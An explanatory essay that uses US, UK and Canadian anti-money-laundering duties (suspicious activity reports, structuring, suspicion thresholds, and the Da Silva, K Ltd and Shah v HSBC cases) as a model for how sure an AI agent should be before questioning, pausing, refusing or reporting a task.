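# Anti-money-laundering duties and bank de-risking as a model for when AI agents should refuse

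## How banks came to watch their customers' payments

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as sending email or making payments, on the instructions of a person or organisation (its principal). Most instructions are harmless, but some that are lawful in themselves may still help a crime, such as paying an invoice, registering a company in another person's name or moving a balance to an account abroad. The agent will seldom have proof either way, so its designers must decide how sure it should be that a task helps a crime before it asks a question, pauses, refuses or reports. Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades. Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime to hide where they came from or make them usable, and laws against it require banks to identify their customers, watch the payments through their accounts and report suspected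 crime to the state. Banks often go further than the law requires and turn away customers who have done nothing wrong.

The difficult cases involve facilitation, which means helping someone else commit or profit from a crime. A man who talks a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud. The bank that moves the money for him, the landlord who rents him an office and the printer who makes his letterhead may all facilitate it while doing their ordinary work. Guilty helpers differ from innocent ones mostly in what they knew or intended, so criminal law generally looks at that. An AI agent told to forge a signature can judge the request by the act itself, but it can't do so when told to pay a supplier, because lawful and unlawful payments look the same and only the surrounding facts differ.

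Banking is the most developed example of a private business required to act on suspicion, partly because of how laundering works. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau in charge of anti-money-laundering rules, describes three steps in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*: placement, in which dirty money enters the financial system; layering, in which transfers between accounts confuse the trail; and integration, in which the money comes out looking clean. A bank therefore provides the services launderers use and holds much of the evidence. Governments have spelled out banks' duties in unusual detail, down to the degree of suspicion that triggers a report, and examiners read banks' files to see whether they complied. Decades of practice have also left a record of what such rules catch and what burdens they impose. People who work on AI have noticed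 the parallel. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes proposals for AI companies to check who their users are and what they want the system for.

### From counting cash to judging customers

The American rules began with cash and required almost no judgement. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records that investigators could follow. A teller could tell whether a transaction had to be reported by counting the cash. According to the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, the reports were meant for many kinds of investigation, from income tax evasion to money laundering. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974.

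Money laundering became a federal crime only in 1986, when law enforcement was looking for new ways to fight drug trafficking. That year's Money Laundering Control Act also outlawed splitting up transactions to stay below the reporting threshold, and it directed banks to set up procedures for complying with the earlier rules.

The larger change came in 1992, when the Annunzio-Wylie Act introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a bank sends to the state when its suspicion reaches the legal threshold. The SAR replaced an older criminal referral form. Banks now had a general duty to judge what a customer might be doing, which they could not do just by counting cash. The Act also let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' compliance programmes. FinCEN (2026) lists the four parts of these programmes, which the industry still calls the pillars: internal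 policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit.

Banks send their reports to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the state body that receives and analyses them. In the United States this is FinCEN, which dates from 1990, and in the UK it is a unit within the National Crime Agency. By 2005 the Egmont Group, the international association of FIUs, had more than 100 members, according to FinCEN's timeline.

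Many countries built similar systems for monitoring payments, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. FATF writes recommendations and assesses how well countries carry them out. The present set, FATF (2012), last amended in June 2026, covers money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Each government turns the recommendations into national law in a form that suits its own legal and financial systems, so banks in London and New York follow related rules that differ in important details.

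After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act extended anti-money-laundering rules to terrorist financing. Unlike laundered money, which comes from a past crime, these funds may be honestly earned and meant for a crime that has not yet happened. The Act also made compliance programmes mandatory, strengthened identity checks and barred American institutions from dealing with foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere.

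The duties then spread to other trades. Securities brokers and casinos had to start reporting suspicious transactions in 2002 and 2003, certain insurers in 2005 and mutual funds in 2006. FinCEN's rules now require compliance programmes at eleven kinds of business, including credit card operators, jewellers and dealers in precious stones. In 2025 Congress added issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar.

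### One payment, from arrival to report

Suppose a company that owns a small bakery opens a bank account, and eight months later $80,000 arrives by wire from abroad. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, describes what should happen next. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of the regulators; BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act.)

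The bank's work started when the baker opened the account. Customer due diligence means identifying customers, understanding what they use the account for, and checking later activity against that. For a company, a 2016 US rule also requires the bank to identify the beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company. So the bank has on file who the baker is and roughly what to expect in the account: card takings, some cash and regular payments to a flour merchant.

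How much a bank should ask at this stage is politically contested. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed that banks no longer be required to collect ownership details again each time an existing company customer opens another account. It also proposed to confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation where other risk factors warrant it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the first change but advises banks to be cautious about the second, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine their reasons for asking.

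Banks then monitor transactions. In a small bank, an employee may read through daily printouts of large transfers. Bigger banks run software that applies rules, such as one that flags a series of $3,000 cash deposits adding up to $30,000 within fifteen days. More adaptive systems compare an account with its own history or with similar customers. Using history alone can mislead, and the FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing shop. Such a shop normally withdraws cash to pay the people who bring it checks, so large cash deposits would look very odd compared with its competitors' activity. But if the shop has always made such deposits, they will look normal in a system that checks only its history.

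The $80,000 is far outside the bakery's pattern, so the software raises an alert. The alert has little legal significance. FFIEC lists an inheritance, a gift and a property sale as ordinary reasons for a sudden large credit, and the deadline for filing a report starts when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious as the regulation defines it, not when the software flags the transaction.

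An analyst now opens the file, reads the due diligence records and perhaps searches the internet for the sender. The bank can also ask the baker about the purpose of the transaction or the source of the funds. Five federal agencies restated on 2 September 2026 that banks may ask such questions, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The bank must never reveal that a suspicion report exists. If the baker produces a letter from the lawyer handling her aunt's estate, the analyst can write down the reason and close the alert. If she cannot say who sent the money, and most of it left for a third country the same afternoon, the file goes to the individual or committee that makes the final decision.

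FFIEC guidance calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment". If a bank has a sound process, has followed it and has decided not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Law enforcement, not the bank, has to work out which crime, if any, is behind the payment. A report is therefore a much weaker claim than an accusation, which helps to explain why the law can require one on fairly little evidence.

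Once the reviewers find the activity suspicious, the bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also phone the authorities immediately. Federal law protects the bank from civil suits over the report. Because the bank has weeks to file, the money will often have moved long before the report reaches FinCEN.

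Filing a report does not oblige the bank to close the baker's account or to keep it open. If the odd payments continue, the bank reviews them over 90 days and files again within 120 days of the last report. Its own procedures should set out when repeated reports go to senior management and lawyers, and when to close the account. The police sometimes want the account left open so they can keep watching it. FFIEC advises the bank to get such a request in writing, but the decision remains the bank's.

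### Red flags

Most of the patterns that set off a review are public. These indicators, known as red flags, warrant a closer look but don't prove wrongdoing on their own. FFIEC's *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"* lists more than a hundred, and many of them are about as consistent with ordinary activity as with crime.

One warning sign is a customer whose telephone is disconnected. A front company may have a dead number, but so may a family that fell behind on the bill. Another is the use of a personal account for business, which can disguise commercial sums as household money but is also how many freelancers start out. A third is a series of small incoming transfers that the customer almost immediately wires to another city or country, when this doesn't fit the customer's history. Fraudsters collect money from victims this way, but relatives pooling money for a funeral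 overseas would produce the same pattern.

The list of red flags for terrorist financing includes funds from a business whose owners share an origin in a higher-risk country. That could describe a front, but it certainly describes many immigrant family restaurants. The flag depends more on who the customers are than on what they did with the account.

An invented example shows why a flag alone is weak evidence. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and a certain flag appears on half of the launderers' accounts and 2% of the honest customers' accounts. The bank will flag 500 launderers and 19,980 honest people. About one flagged customer in 41 is guilty, although the flag is 25 times as common among the guilty. Questioning every flagged customer would cause some irritation, but closing all their accounts would expel roughly forty honest customers for each launderer. FFIEC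 likewise says that the mere presence of a red flag is not evidence of crime, and that closer scrutiny should establish whether the activity has a reasonable business or legal purpose.

### Four duties and the risk-based approach

The baker's bank had several duties, which start at different points. The duty to inquire starts earliest, when a payment looks unusual for the customer, and the bank may only need to check the file or ask a question. The duty to report starts when suspicion reaches the legal threshold. The bank then informs the state and, in the American system, can often carry on. The duty to refuse a transaction generally requires more than that suspicion. A banker who moves money knowing that it comes from crime risks personally committing the laundering offence. In the UK, a bank that has a suspicion can send the authorities a consent request, which asks them for a defence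 before it goes ahead.

Sanctions work differently. Governments publish lists of people, companies and countries with whom dealings are banned, and banks screen customers and payments against them. A bank can be liable for dealing with a party that is listed or otherwise covered by the ban, even if it suspected nothing. It may therefore have to report a payment that it is free to make, and block a payment to a listed person whom its staff believe to be blameless. These rules could not be represented on a single scale from "comply" to "refuse".

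No bank can examine every payment as closely as the baker's $80,000, and the FFIEC accepts that banks cannot detect all the illicit money passing through them. Under the risk-based approach, banks should scrutinize each customer and transaction in proportion to its risk. A salaried employee with a savings account gets light checks, while a company with hidden owners and business in several secrecy havens gets heavy ones.

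In February 2025, FATF revised its standards so that countries must allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is lower. FATF (2025) linked the change to the roughly 1.4 billion people who still have no bank account. American regulators are moving in a similar direction. A FinCEN proposal of April 2026 would direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers and activities, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). In July, the Federal Reserve proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and leaving isolated technical ones alone.

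Banks may not relax, because the risk-based approach leaves them to judge the risk and lets examiners second-guess them afterwards. When FinCEN asked in 2020 how to make compliance programmes more effective, respondents complained that unclear or inconsistent expectations among examiners made it hard to decide where to put resources. The penalties are also mainly for doing too little to prevent money laundering. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a securities broker, $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, while a bank that needlessly turns away a baker may lose little beyond her fees. When a type of customer costs more to check than it brings in, the cheapest course can be to stop serving the whole category, even though the approach calls for judging each customer separately.

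## Structured cash deposits and the threshold of suspicion

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,700 in cash on Monday, $9,600 on Thursday and $9,800 the next Monday, and continues this way twice a week. In the United States, a bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. His deposits are always a little under that amount, so they never trigger a report. He may be keeping them low to avoid one, or his restaurant may take in about that much between trips to the bank.

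If he is avoiding the report, he is committing a crime called structuring, even if he earned every dollar by selling dinners. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, the section of the examiners' manual on structuring, quotes the legal definition. A person structures by making cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions, to evade the report. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet for the public, gives the example of a man with $15,000 in cash from selling his truck. An edition of the leaflet archived in 2009 put the maximum penalty at five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and double that for structuring more than $100,000 in twelve months. The restaurant owner's deposits would pass $100,000 in under six weeks.

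A customer's cash deposits look the same whether he is guilty or innocent, because only his purpose differs and the bank cannot see it. The bank therefore needs to know how strongly it must suspect a guilty purpose, and on what basis, before it has to report him.

### What the American rule requires

The duty comes from section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. It applies when someone makes or attempts transactions through a bank that come to at least $5,000, singly or together, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

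- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is moving it to disguise such money.
- The customer has designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, which includes structuring.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

The words about a reasonable explanation appear only in the last item, so a strange payment with a good explanation is not reportable under that item. An explanation also matters in a structuring case, because it can help show what the customer was trying to do, but it has to account for the size and timing of the deposits. Proof that the restaurant earns its cash legally would not clear an owner who is splitting that cash into smaller deposits to avoid a report.

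American banks are free to ask for an explanation. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), discussing the underlying transactions does not breach confidentiality, even if a well-informed person could deduce from them that a report exists. FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence unit, is more cautious. In its guidance on suspicious transactions, it tells businesses not to request information they wouldn't normally request if they believe that doing so would tip off the client.

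The $5,000 minimum does little to narrow the American duty, since a single deposit by the restaurant owner exceeds it. According to FFIEC, a bank must also report insider abuse involving any amount, and crimes involving $25,000 or more even when it has no suspect. Canada has no minimum for suspicious transactions.

### Adding the facts one at a time

At first the bank knows only the amounts of the deposits. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other agencies said in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that one or more transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the currency report. FinCEN explained that it did not want banks to spend resources on work that gives investigators nothing they need.

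The answer did not change the law. *Appendix G* already warned against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring. It advises the bank to consider the nature of the transactions, the history of the account and whatever else the bank knows about the customer. So the restaurant owner's deposits justify reviewing his file, but the bank does not yet have to report him.

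According to the file, the restaurant has taken in about $2,800 a day in cash for three years, and its card receipts are just as regular. The owner says his insurer covers no more than $10,000 in the safe, so he makes a deposit when the cash approaches that limit. His explanation fits the records, so the bank can close the matter.

Other lawful businesses fall into similar patterns. *The Bank Secrecy Act*, an article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes a ticket broker who holds on to his cash in case demand picks up. When it doesn't, he deposits $8,000, and another $8,000 the next day. Over six months, his seemingly structured deposits exceed $300,000.

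The same check could have counted against the restaurant owner. Takings from real sales rise over a holiday weekend and fall in a snowstorm. If his card receipts had doubled in December while his cash deposits stayed at $9,700, the analyst would have wanted to know where the rest of the cash went.

Now the owner asks a teller what the limit is. FINTRAC's examples of how suspicion may arise include a person who asks several questions about reporting obligations and one who wants to know how to avoid a report. Asking how to avoid a report is much stronger evidence. People may ask about a limit because they want to comply with it, and FinCEN printed its leaflet partly to inform them. The bank has reason to suspect structuring if the owner asks how to stay below the limit, because he has come close to stating his purpose. If he only asks what the limit is, the insurance explanation is still plausible,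 and reasonable bankers could disagree about whether to suspect him.

Suppose he asked only the milder question. The following week he deposits $7,000 at one branch on Monday and $7,000 at another across town on Tuesday. FinCEN's ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) describes this method, in which a customer arranges several transactions, over one or more days and at one or more branches, to get around the reporting rules. The insurance limit explains why he makes frequent deposits, but not why he used a second branch. Because the bank now has reason to suspect evasion and the sum is above $5,000, it must file a SAR. If he had made both deposits on Monday, the bank would also have had to file the currency report, because it must add up a customer's cash for the day.

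### Actual suspicion and reasonable grounds in English law

English law does not require banks to routinely report large cash deposits, so an English bank would instead worry that some of the restaurant's cash came from crime, perhaps from a drug dealer who passes his money through the till. The leading case on what counts as suspicion is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Da Silva* (2006).

Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and submitted time sheets for employees who did no work, and their wages went into two of her bank accounts. A jury acquitted her of taking part in the fraud but convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds, an offence that required her to know or suspect that he was, or had been, engaged in crime. The trial judge had told the jurors that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would count as suspicion.

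The Court of Appeal found that these words were liable to mislead. A person who suspects something must think there is "a possibility, which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, firmly grounded or even reasonable. The court upheld the conviction because the evidence was strong and the judge's error was technical.

This test sets a low threshold and depends on what the person actually thought. If a teller seriously thinks the restaurant may be laundering drug money, she suspects it, even if she can't give a good reason. The court recognised that someone might entertain a suspicion and then honestly dismiss it as unworthy, contrary to the evidence or outweighed by other considerations, and that a judge might then need to direct the jury carefully. A teller who had checked the restaurant's takings and dropped her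 suspicion could rely on this.

Da Silva's lawyer argued that Parliament could not have meant to punish a suspicion without reasonable grounds. The judges refused to read those words into the offence, because a neighbouring section of the same Act contained them. They also thought the problem would rarely arise, since a jury is very unlikely to find that someone suspected a crime for no reason.

The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, now in force, uses both formulas. The offence of facilitating laundering still depends on knowledge or actual suspicion. The offences of failing to report cover staff in banks and other regulated businesses who suspect laundering or have reasonable grounds to suspect it.

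The UK Supreme Court explained such objective wording most fully in a case about terrorist funding, *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018). The defendants faced charges of sending money abroad when they knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it might fund terrorism. They argued that the offence required actual suspicion. The court disagreed, partly because of the offence's history. The 1976 and 1984 versions had required a person to know or suspect, but in 1989 Parliament replaced "suspecting" with "having reasonable cause to suspect". The judges concluded that Parliament can only have meant to remove the need to prove actual suspicion.

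The prosecution must still show that a reasonable person who knew what the accused knew "would (not might or could) suspect" a terrorist use, so someone who had no worrying information commits no offence. For that reason the court rejected the label of strict liability, which means liability regardless of what the person knew or intended.

Legislators have combined actual suspicion and reasonable grounds in different ways. An older terrorism statute, which the Supreme Court discussed for contrast, let a constable arrest someone only if the constable both suspected the person and had reasonable grounds. Requiring both protects people from arrest on a whim. A British bank must report if either is present, and the American phrase "suspects, or has reason to suspect" also requires only one. A teller who seriously suspects the restaurant owner on poor grounds therefore has a duty to report, and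 so does a colleague who sees both branch deposits on her screen and thinks nothing of them.

### One scale, without percentages

Canada requires reasonable grounds to suspect in every case, a threshold FINTRAC places between two others. The lower one, simple suspicion, is a hunch without supporting facts, and it may prompt a business to look at related transactions. Reasonable grounds to suspect exist when facts, context and red flags point to a possible offence. The business doesn't have to verify them, but it must be able to explain its suspicion so that someone with similar knowledge, experience or training would probably agree. The higher threshold, reasonable grounds to believe, requires verified facts that make an offence probable. Canadian police must meet it before a court will order a bank to hand over documents.

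FINTRAC's guidance does not bind the courts, but *Reporting suspicious transactions*, an article on a legal blog, makes the same main point about Canadian law: merely being suspicious does not meet the legal test.

American criminal procedure has two more thresholds. Police need probable cause to arrest someone or get a search warrant, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The table lists all of these thresholds in rough order, with invented evidence against the restaurant owner for the higher ones.

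| Threshold | What it takes | What may follow | The restaurant owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple suspicion (Canada) | A hunch without facts | A closer look | He seems nervous at the counter |
| Suspicion (England) | Someone actually thinks crime is a more than fanciful possibility | A report to the authorities | The teller hears his question and seriously wonders about the cash |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect (Canada, UK); reason to suspect (US) | Facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect | A report to the authorities | He splits $14,000 between two branches |
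| Reasonable grounds to believe (Canada); probable cause (US) | Facts that make crime a fair probability | A court order for documents, a search or an arrest | Till records show that he had all $14,000 on Monday, and his bookkeeper says he wanted to avoid "the form" |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt | A conviction | His own messages confirm the plan, and no innocent account fits them |

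The order is approximate because the thresholds do not all measure the same thing. The English test concerns a person's state of mind, while the Canadian ones combine the likelihood of a crime with the quality of the evidence for it. The thresholds also belong to different stages of an investigation. *Da Silva* quotes Lord Devlin's view, from an earlier case, that suspicion comes at or near the start of an investigation and prima facie proof (enough evidence to make out a case) comes at the end. A bank that waited for such proof before reporting would have to finish the investigation its report is supposed to start.

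Courts have refused to attach percentages to standards like those in the table. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that probable cause cannot be turned into percentages because it depends on all the circumstances together. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), Nevada's highest court overturned a conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that reasonable doubt was at about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The court feared that such numbers could lower the prosecution's burden and confuse the jury. The judges in *Da Silva* would not even add an adjective such as "clear" to "suspicion", because that would have changed the test Parliament chose.

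A percentage would also be hard to apply at a bank. Suppose 5% of restaurants with deposits just under $10,000 are structuring. The share might be 30% among those whose owners have asked about the reporting threshold, and 8% among those that also have a $10,000 insurance limit. The restaurant owner belongs to all three groups, so a bank could reach almost any answer by choosing which one to use, and nobody has counted any of them. Software can produce a score, but FINTRAC asks for an account of the facts and reasoning that another person can check.

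### Whether the law should punish a failure to suspect

The main argument for an objective threshold is that it catches carelessness. Suppose a different teller handles each of the restaurant owner's deposits, and none of them thinks about it. If only actual suspicion counted, the bank would have no duty to report, and it would be safest when its staff noticed least. Under an objective test, the pattern in the bank's records can be enough to create the duty. FinCEN's 2005 ruling concludes that a bank needs systems for finding suspicious activity, because without them it cannot be sure it is reporting what it should. The separate doctrine of willful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid confirming what they believe is probably true, so it would not reach tellers who never thought about the matter.

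An objective test can also punish an honest mistake. Suppose that, when the owner had asked about the limit but had not yet used a second branch, an analyst weighed the question against three years of steady takings and closed the file. A year later, the police discover that the restaurant was laundering drug money. Anyone reviewing the analyst's decision now knows about the laundering, which makes the owner's ambiguous question look like a confession. Under *Da Silva*, the analyst could answer that he had honestly dismissed the suspicion, but under the objective test his honesty would not settle the matter.

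The UK Supreme Court replied that a person who misses what a reasonable person would have seen is less culpable than one who knows, but not blameless, and that the sentence can reflect the difference. The word "would" also gives the analyst some protection, because the prosecution has not proved its case if reasonable bankers might have disagreed about the restaurant owner. This answers much of the objection in principle, though it depends on judges and examiners setting aside what they learned later.

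Critics also fear defensive reporting, in which banks file mainly to protect themselves. Since the law shields banks that file and penalises those that don't, an analyst who isn't sure what a reasonable person would suspect can remove most of the risk by sending the report. In a letter to FinCEN from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen French Hill and Warren Davidson complained that the present system leads banks to file defensive reports of little value. But they blamed outdated dollar limits and penalties for unimportant procedural failures, not the words "reason to suspect".

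Lawmakers in both parties support raising the dollar limits, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs* (2026). A House bill would raise the limit for currency reports to $30,000 and the SAR floor to $10,000, according to ICBA, the community banks' trade association. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering higher limits and may take into account how long a bank has known the customer. A $30,000 currency limit would help the restaurant owner, because deposits of $9,700 would no longer look like an attempt to avoid the currency report. The higher SAR floor would make little difference to him, since his deposits total more than $10,000 every week.

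The government has lowered the reporting threshold in some places. Morrison Foerster describes an order that requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027. Some honest businesses will fall just below any fixed threshold, and lowering it changes which businesses those are.

The 2025 FAQs contain better evidence that banks do more than they must when a rule is unclear. In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. This gradually came to look like a requirement to review each customer separately after a report. The agencies have now said that neither the review nor the 90-day timetable is required, and that a bank need not document a decision not to file. If a bank does document one, a short statement is usually enough.

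Replacing the objective test with one of actual suspicion would not necessarily reduce defensive reports. The English threshold for actual suspicion is so low that a nervous employee can easily meet it and must then report even a poorly founded worry. Canada's test filters out more of these hunches because it always requires reasonable grounds, meaning reasons that a colleague could accept. Banks would probably send fewer weak reports under such a test, and careless banks would still be liable for missing what was in their own records.

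## Shah v HSBC: pausing a payment versus reporting it and carrying on

A bank that suspects a customer has to decide what to do with the payment he has asked for. An American bank can usually make the payment and report it afterwards. A British bank generally has to pause the payment and ask the authorities for a defence against money-laundering charges, and the customer may wait days or weeks without his money or an explanation. Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC's private bank in London for more than $300 million after it delayed four of his payments in this way.

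*Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court's trial judgment, sets out the facts. In July 2006 Shah moved about $28 million to HSBC from Crédit Agricole in Geneva. He said that someone was trying to access his Swiss account and that he would soon want the money returned there. On 20 September he told HSBC to send it back. The bank replied the next day that it could not, because it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". It had told the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), the forerunner of the National Crime Agency, that it suspected the money came from crime, and had asked for permission to make the transfer. SOCA agreed on 2 October and the money left the following day.

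While he waited, Shah asked HSBC to pay $7,282.50 to a former employee, Mr Kabra, and the bank delayed that payment too. Kabra reported Shah to the Zimbabwean police as a suspected money launderer, and on 5 October they searched his home and office. The Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe then demanded an explanation, which he couldn't give because HSBC would not tell him what it had reported or to whom. In December the Reserve Bank made him move his investments into government securities. It seized these in April 2007, valuing them at about $307 million, and returned them in June without all the interest. Most of Shah's claim was for lost interest.

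HSBC had meanwhile given him notice that it was closing his account. In February 2007 it paused two more transfers, of $8.9 million and about £458,000, each for roughly a week or less. The officer who reported them had no separate suspicion about that money and sought consent only because of the two earlier reports.

### How a British bank asks for consent

The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 contains three principal money laundering offences. Section 327 covers hiding, converting or moving criminal property, and section 329 covers acquiring, using or possessing it. Section 328 matters most to banks because it covers facilitation, which means joining an arrangement that one knows or suspects will help someone else acquire, keep, use or control criminal property. The maximum sentence for each of the three offences is 14 years.

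If the money turns out to be clean, nobody has committed an offence. But a bank can seldom find that out in time, so one that suspects a payment and makes it anyway is gambling with its employees' liberty. A consent request removes the risk. It works as follows:

1. An employee reports a suspicion to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether he shares it.
2. If he does, he sends the financial intelligence unit a suspicious activity report that describes the transaction and asks for a defence. The bank must not carry out the transaction in the meantime.
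3. A notice period of seven working days begins on the next working day. According to the unit's magazine, UKFIU's *SARs in Action* (2026), staff check each request for risk, existing police interest and the chance of recovering money. They may ask the bank for more detail, and if it doesn't answer they can close the request. A new request restarts the clock.
4. If the unit agrees, or does not refuse before the seven days are up, the bank may go ahead. SOCA approved Shah's first transfer on the last day.
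5. If the unit refuses, a moratorium of 31 calendar days begins, in which the authorities can ask a court to freeze the money. If no court order arrives by the end, the bank may make the payment.
6. Since the Criminal Finances Act 2017, a judge can extend the moratorium in steps of up to 31 days, for as much as 186 days more.

Banks operating a customer's account can skip the request for consent when the sum is small, but they must still report their suspicion. Parliament first set the limit at £250. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, the limit rose to £1,000 and then, in July 2025, to £3,000. Kabra's $7,282.50 was worth about £3,800 in 2006, so it would still exceed the limit.

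Consent protects the bank but does not clear the customer of suspicion. Gary Walters, the detective who looked into Shah's affairs, testified that he could consent to a transaction and still plan to act against the person making it.

### The customer's position during the pause

About a year before Shah's transfer, a mobile phone trader asked the courts to end a pause early. In the Court of Appeal case *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006), the trader had told NatWest on 22 August 2005 to pay a supplier £235,000. The bank replied the next day that it could not comply or discuss the matter. The trader applied for an injunction ordering NatWest to pay, and a judge refused. Customs officers, who handled the request for consent, first withheld it and then granted it on 15 September, so the supplier waited more than three weeks.

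The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge that the law had made the payment temporarily illegal, so the contract between bank and customer was suspended and the trader had no right to enforce. It added that even if that analysis was wrong, no court should order a bank to do something that could be a crime. The trader's barrister complained that NatWest's only grounds were that the deal involved mobile phones and that the trader's own buyer had paid from an offshore account. The judges replied that the bank had to have an actual suspicion but did not need reasonable grounds for it. A letter from the bank's solicitor was enough evidence of that suspicion, and the trader could not cross-examine anyone at the bank.

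Lord Justice Longmore defended this as "a precise and workable balance of conflicting interests". His defence relied heavily on the pause being short: seven working days in most cases, and 31 days more unless the authorities went to court. The 2017 extension has weakened that argument, because a customer can now lose the use of the money for about seven months before anyone obtains a freezing order. A judge must approve each extension, which gives the customer some protection, but the judge can exclude the customer from part of the hearing.

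### What HSBC had to prove

Shah sued after the pauses had ended. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of his case without a trial, relying on a statement from HSBC's solicitor that several unnamed employees had been suspicious. The Court of Appeal's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010) reversed part of that decision. Longmore, who also gave this judgment, explained that *K Ltd* concerned an emergency application made while an investigation might be in progress, and that there would be far less to protect by the time of an ordinary trial. HSBC therefore had to prove that it had suspected laundering, since otherwise any bank could ignore its customers' instructions without a court ever reviewing the decision.

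The court also ruled that Shah could not win by showing that the suspicion was irrational or caused by HSBC's own carelessness, because English law requires only that the suspicion existed. He further argued that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program would not be a human being's suspicion, and so would fall outside the Act. The judges accepted that this position "may be less clear in theory", but they found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input. They did not have to decide what would happen if a bank let software file reports by itself.

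The two sides next disputed the disclosure of documents. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011) describes a second appeal, in which the court held that a bank must disclose enough to establish that it was suspicious when it made its report. HSBC had handed over anonymised internal memos, and one judge suggested that this was more than the law required.

At the trial, the suspicion that counted was that of the nominated officer, Michael Wigley. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year from HSBC's British businesses and passed on about 4,500. He gave seven reasons for suspecting Shah:

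- Colleagues who knew the account were suspicious.
- The money had gone from Geneva to London and back within months, which looked like layering.
- Shah's explanation seemed implausible.
- Nobody had ever asked Wigley to seek consent for a larger sum.
- There had been earlier concerns about the account.
- He didn't know where the money had come from before Geneva.
- Shah had connections with Zimbabwe, which Wigley believed was on a list of high-risk countries.

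Several of these reasons held up badly during Wigley's six days in the witness box. Shah's account manager had checked his explanation with Crédit Agricole and had told a colleague so by telephone on the day of the report. Wigley did not know this, and agreed that speaking to her would have removed his doubts about the explanation. He also admitted that his report to SOCA was badly worded and left out information it should have included. If HSBC's liability had depended on reasonable care, these admissions could have been very damaging. But the judge had to decide only whether Wigley honestly suspected that the money was criminal, and found that he did.

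HSBC still needed a legal reason for disobeying its customer. By then both sides accepted that Shah's money was clean, so paying it out would not have been a crime, and HSBC could not rely on illegality as NatWest had. The High Court instead read an unwritten term into the contract that allowed the bank to refuse an instruction while it suspected laundering and lacked consent. Shah's barrister called the term "ridiculously wide", since it would protect even a negligent bank, and pointed out that some banks had written such a clause into their contracts. The judge thought the balance struck by the Act required the term.

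Shah would have lost even without that term. The judge found that the Reserve Bank of Zimbabwe was probably investigating him before September 2006, that these earlier concerns led it to seize his assets, and that HSBC could not have foreseen Kabra's accusation. The case is therefore poor evidence that a pause of less than two weeks cost Shah $300 million. But it established that when an honest suspicion turns out to be wrong, the customer normally bears any loss from the delay.

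### What the bank may tell the customer

Shah also sued HSBC for withholding information. He had asked for the name of the authority, the reference numbers and the facts behind the reports, so that he could clear himself in Zimbabwe. HSBC replied that answering might amount to tipping off, the offence of revealing that someone has made a suspicion report or that an investigation is under way. In the UK the offence depends on whether the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. A bank often cannot tell, because the police do not have to say whether they are investigating or whom.

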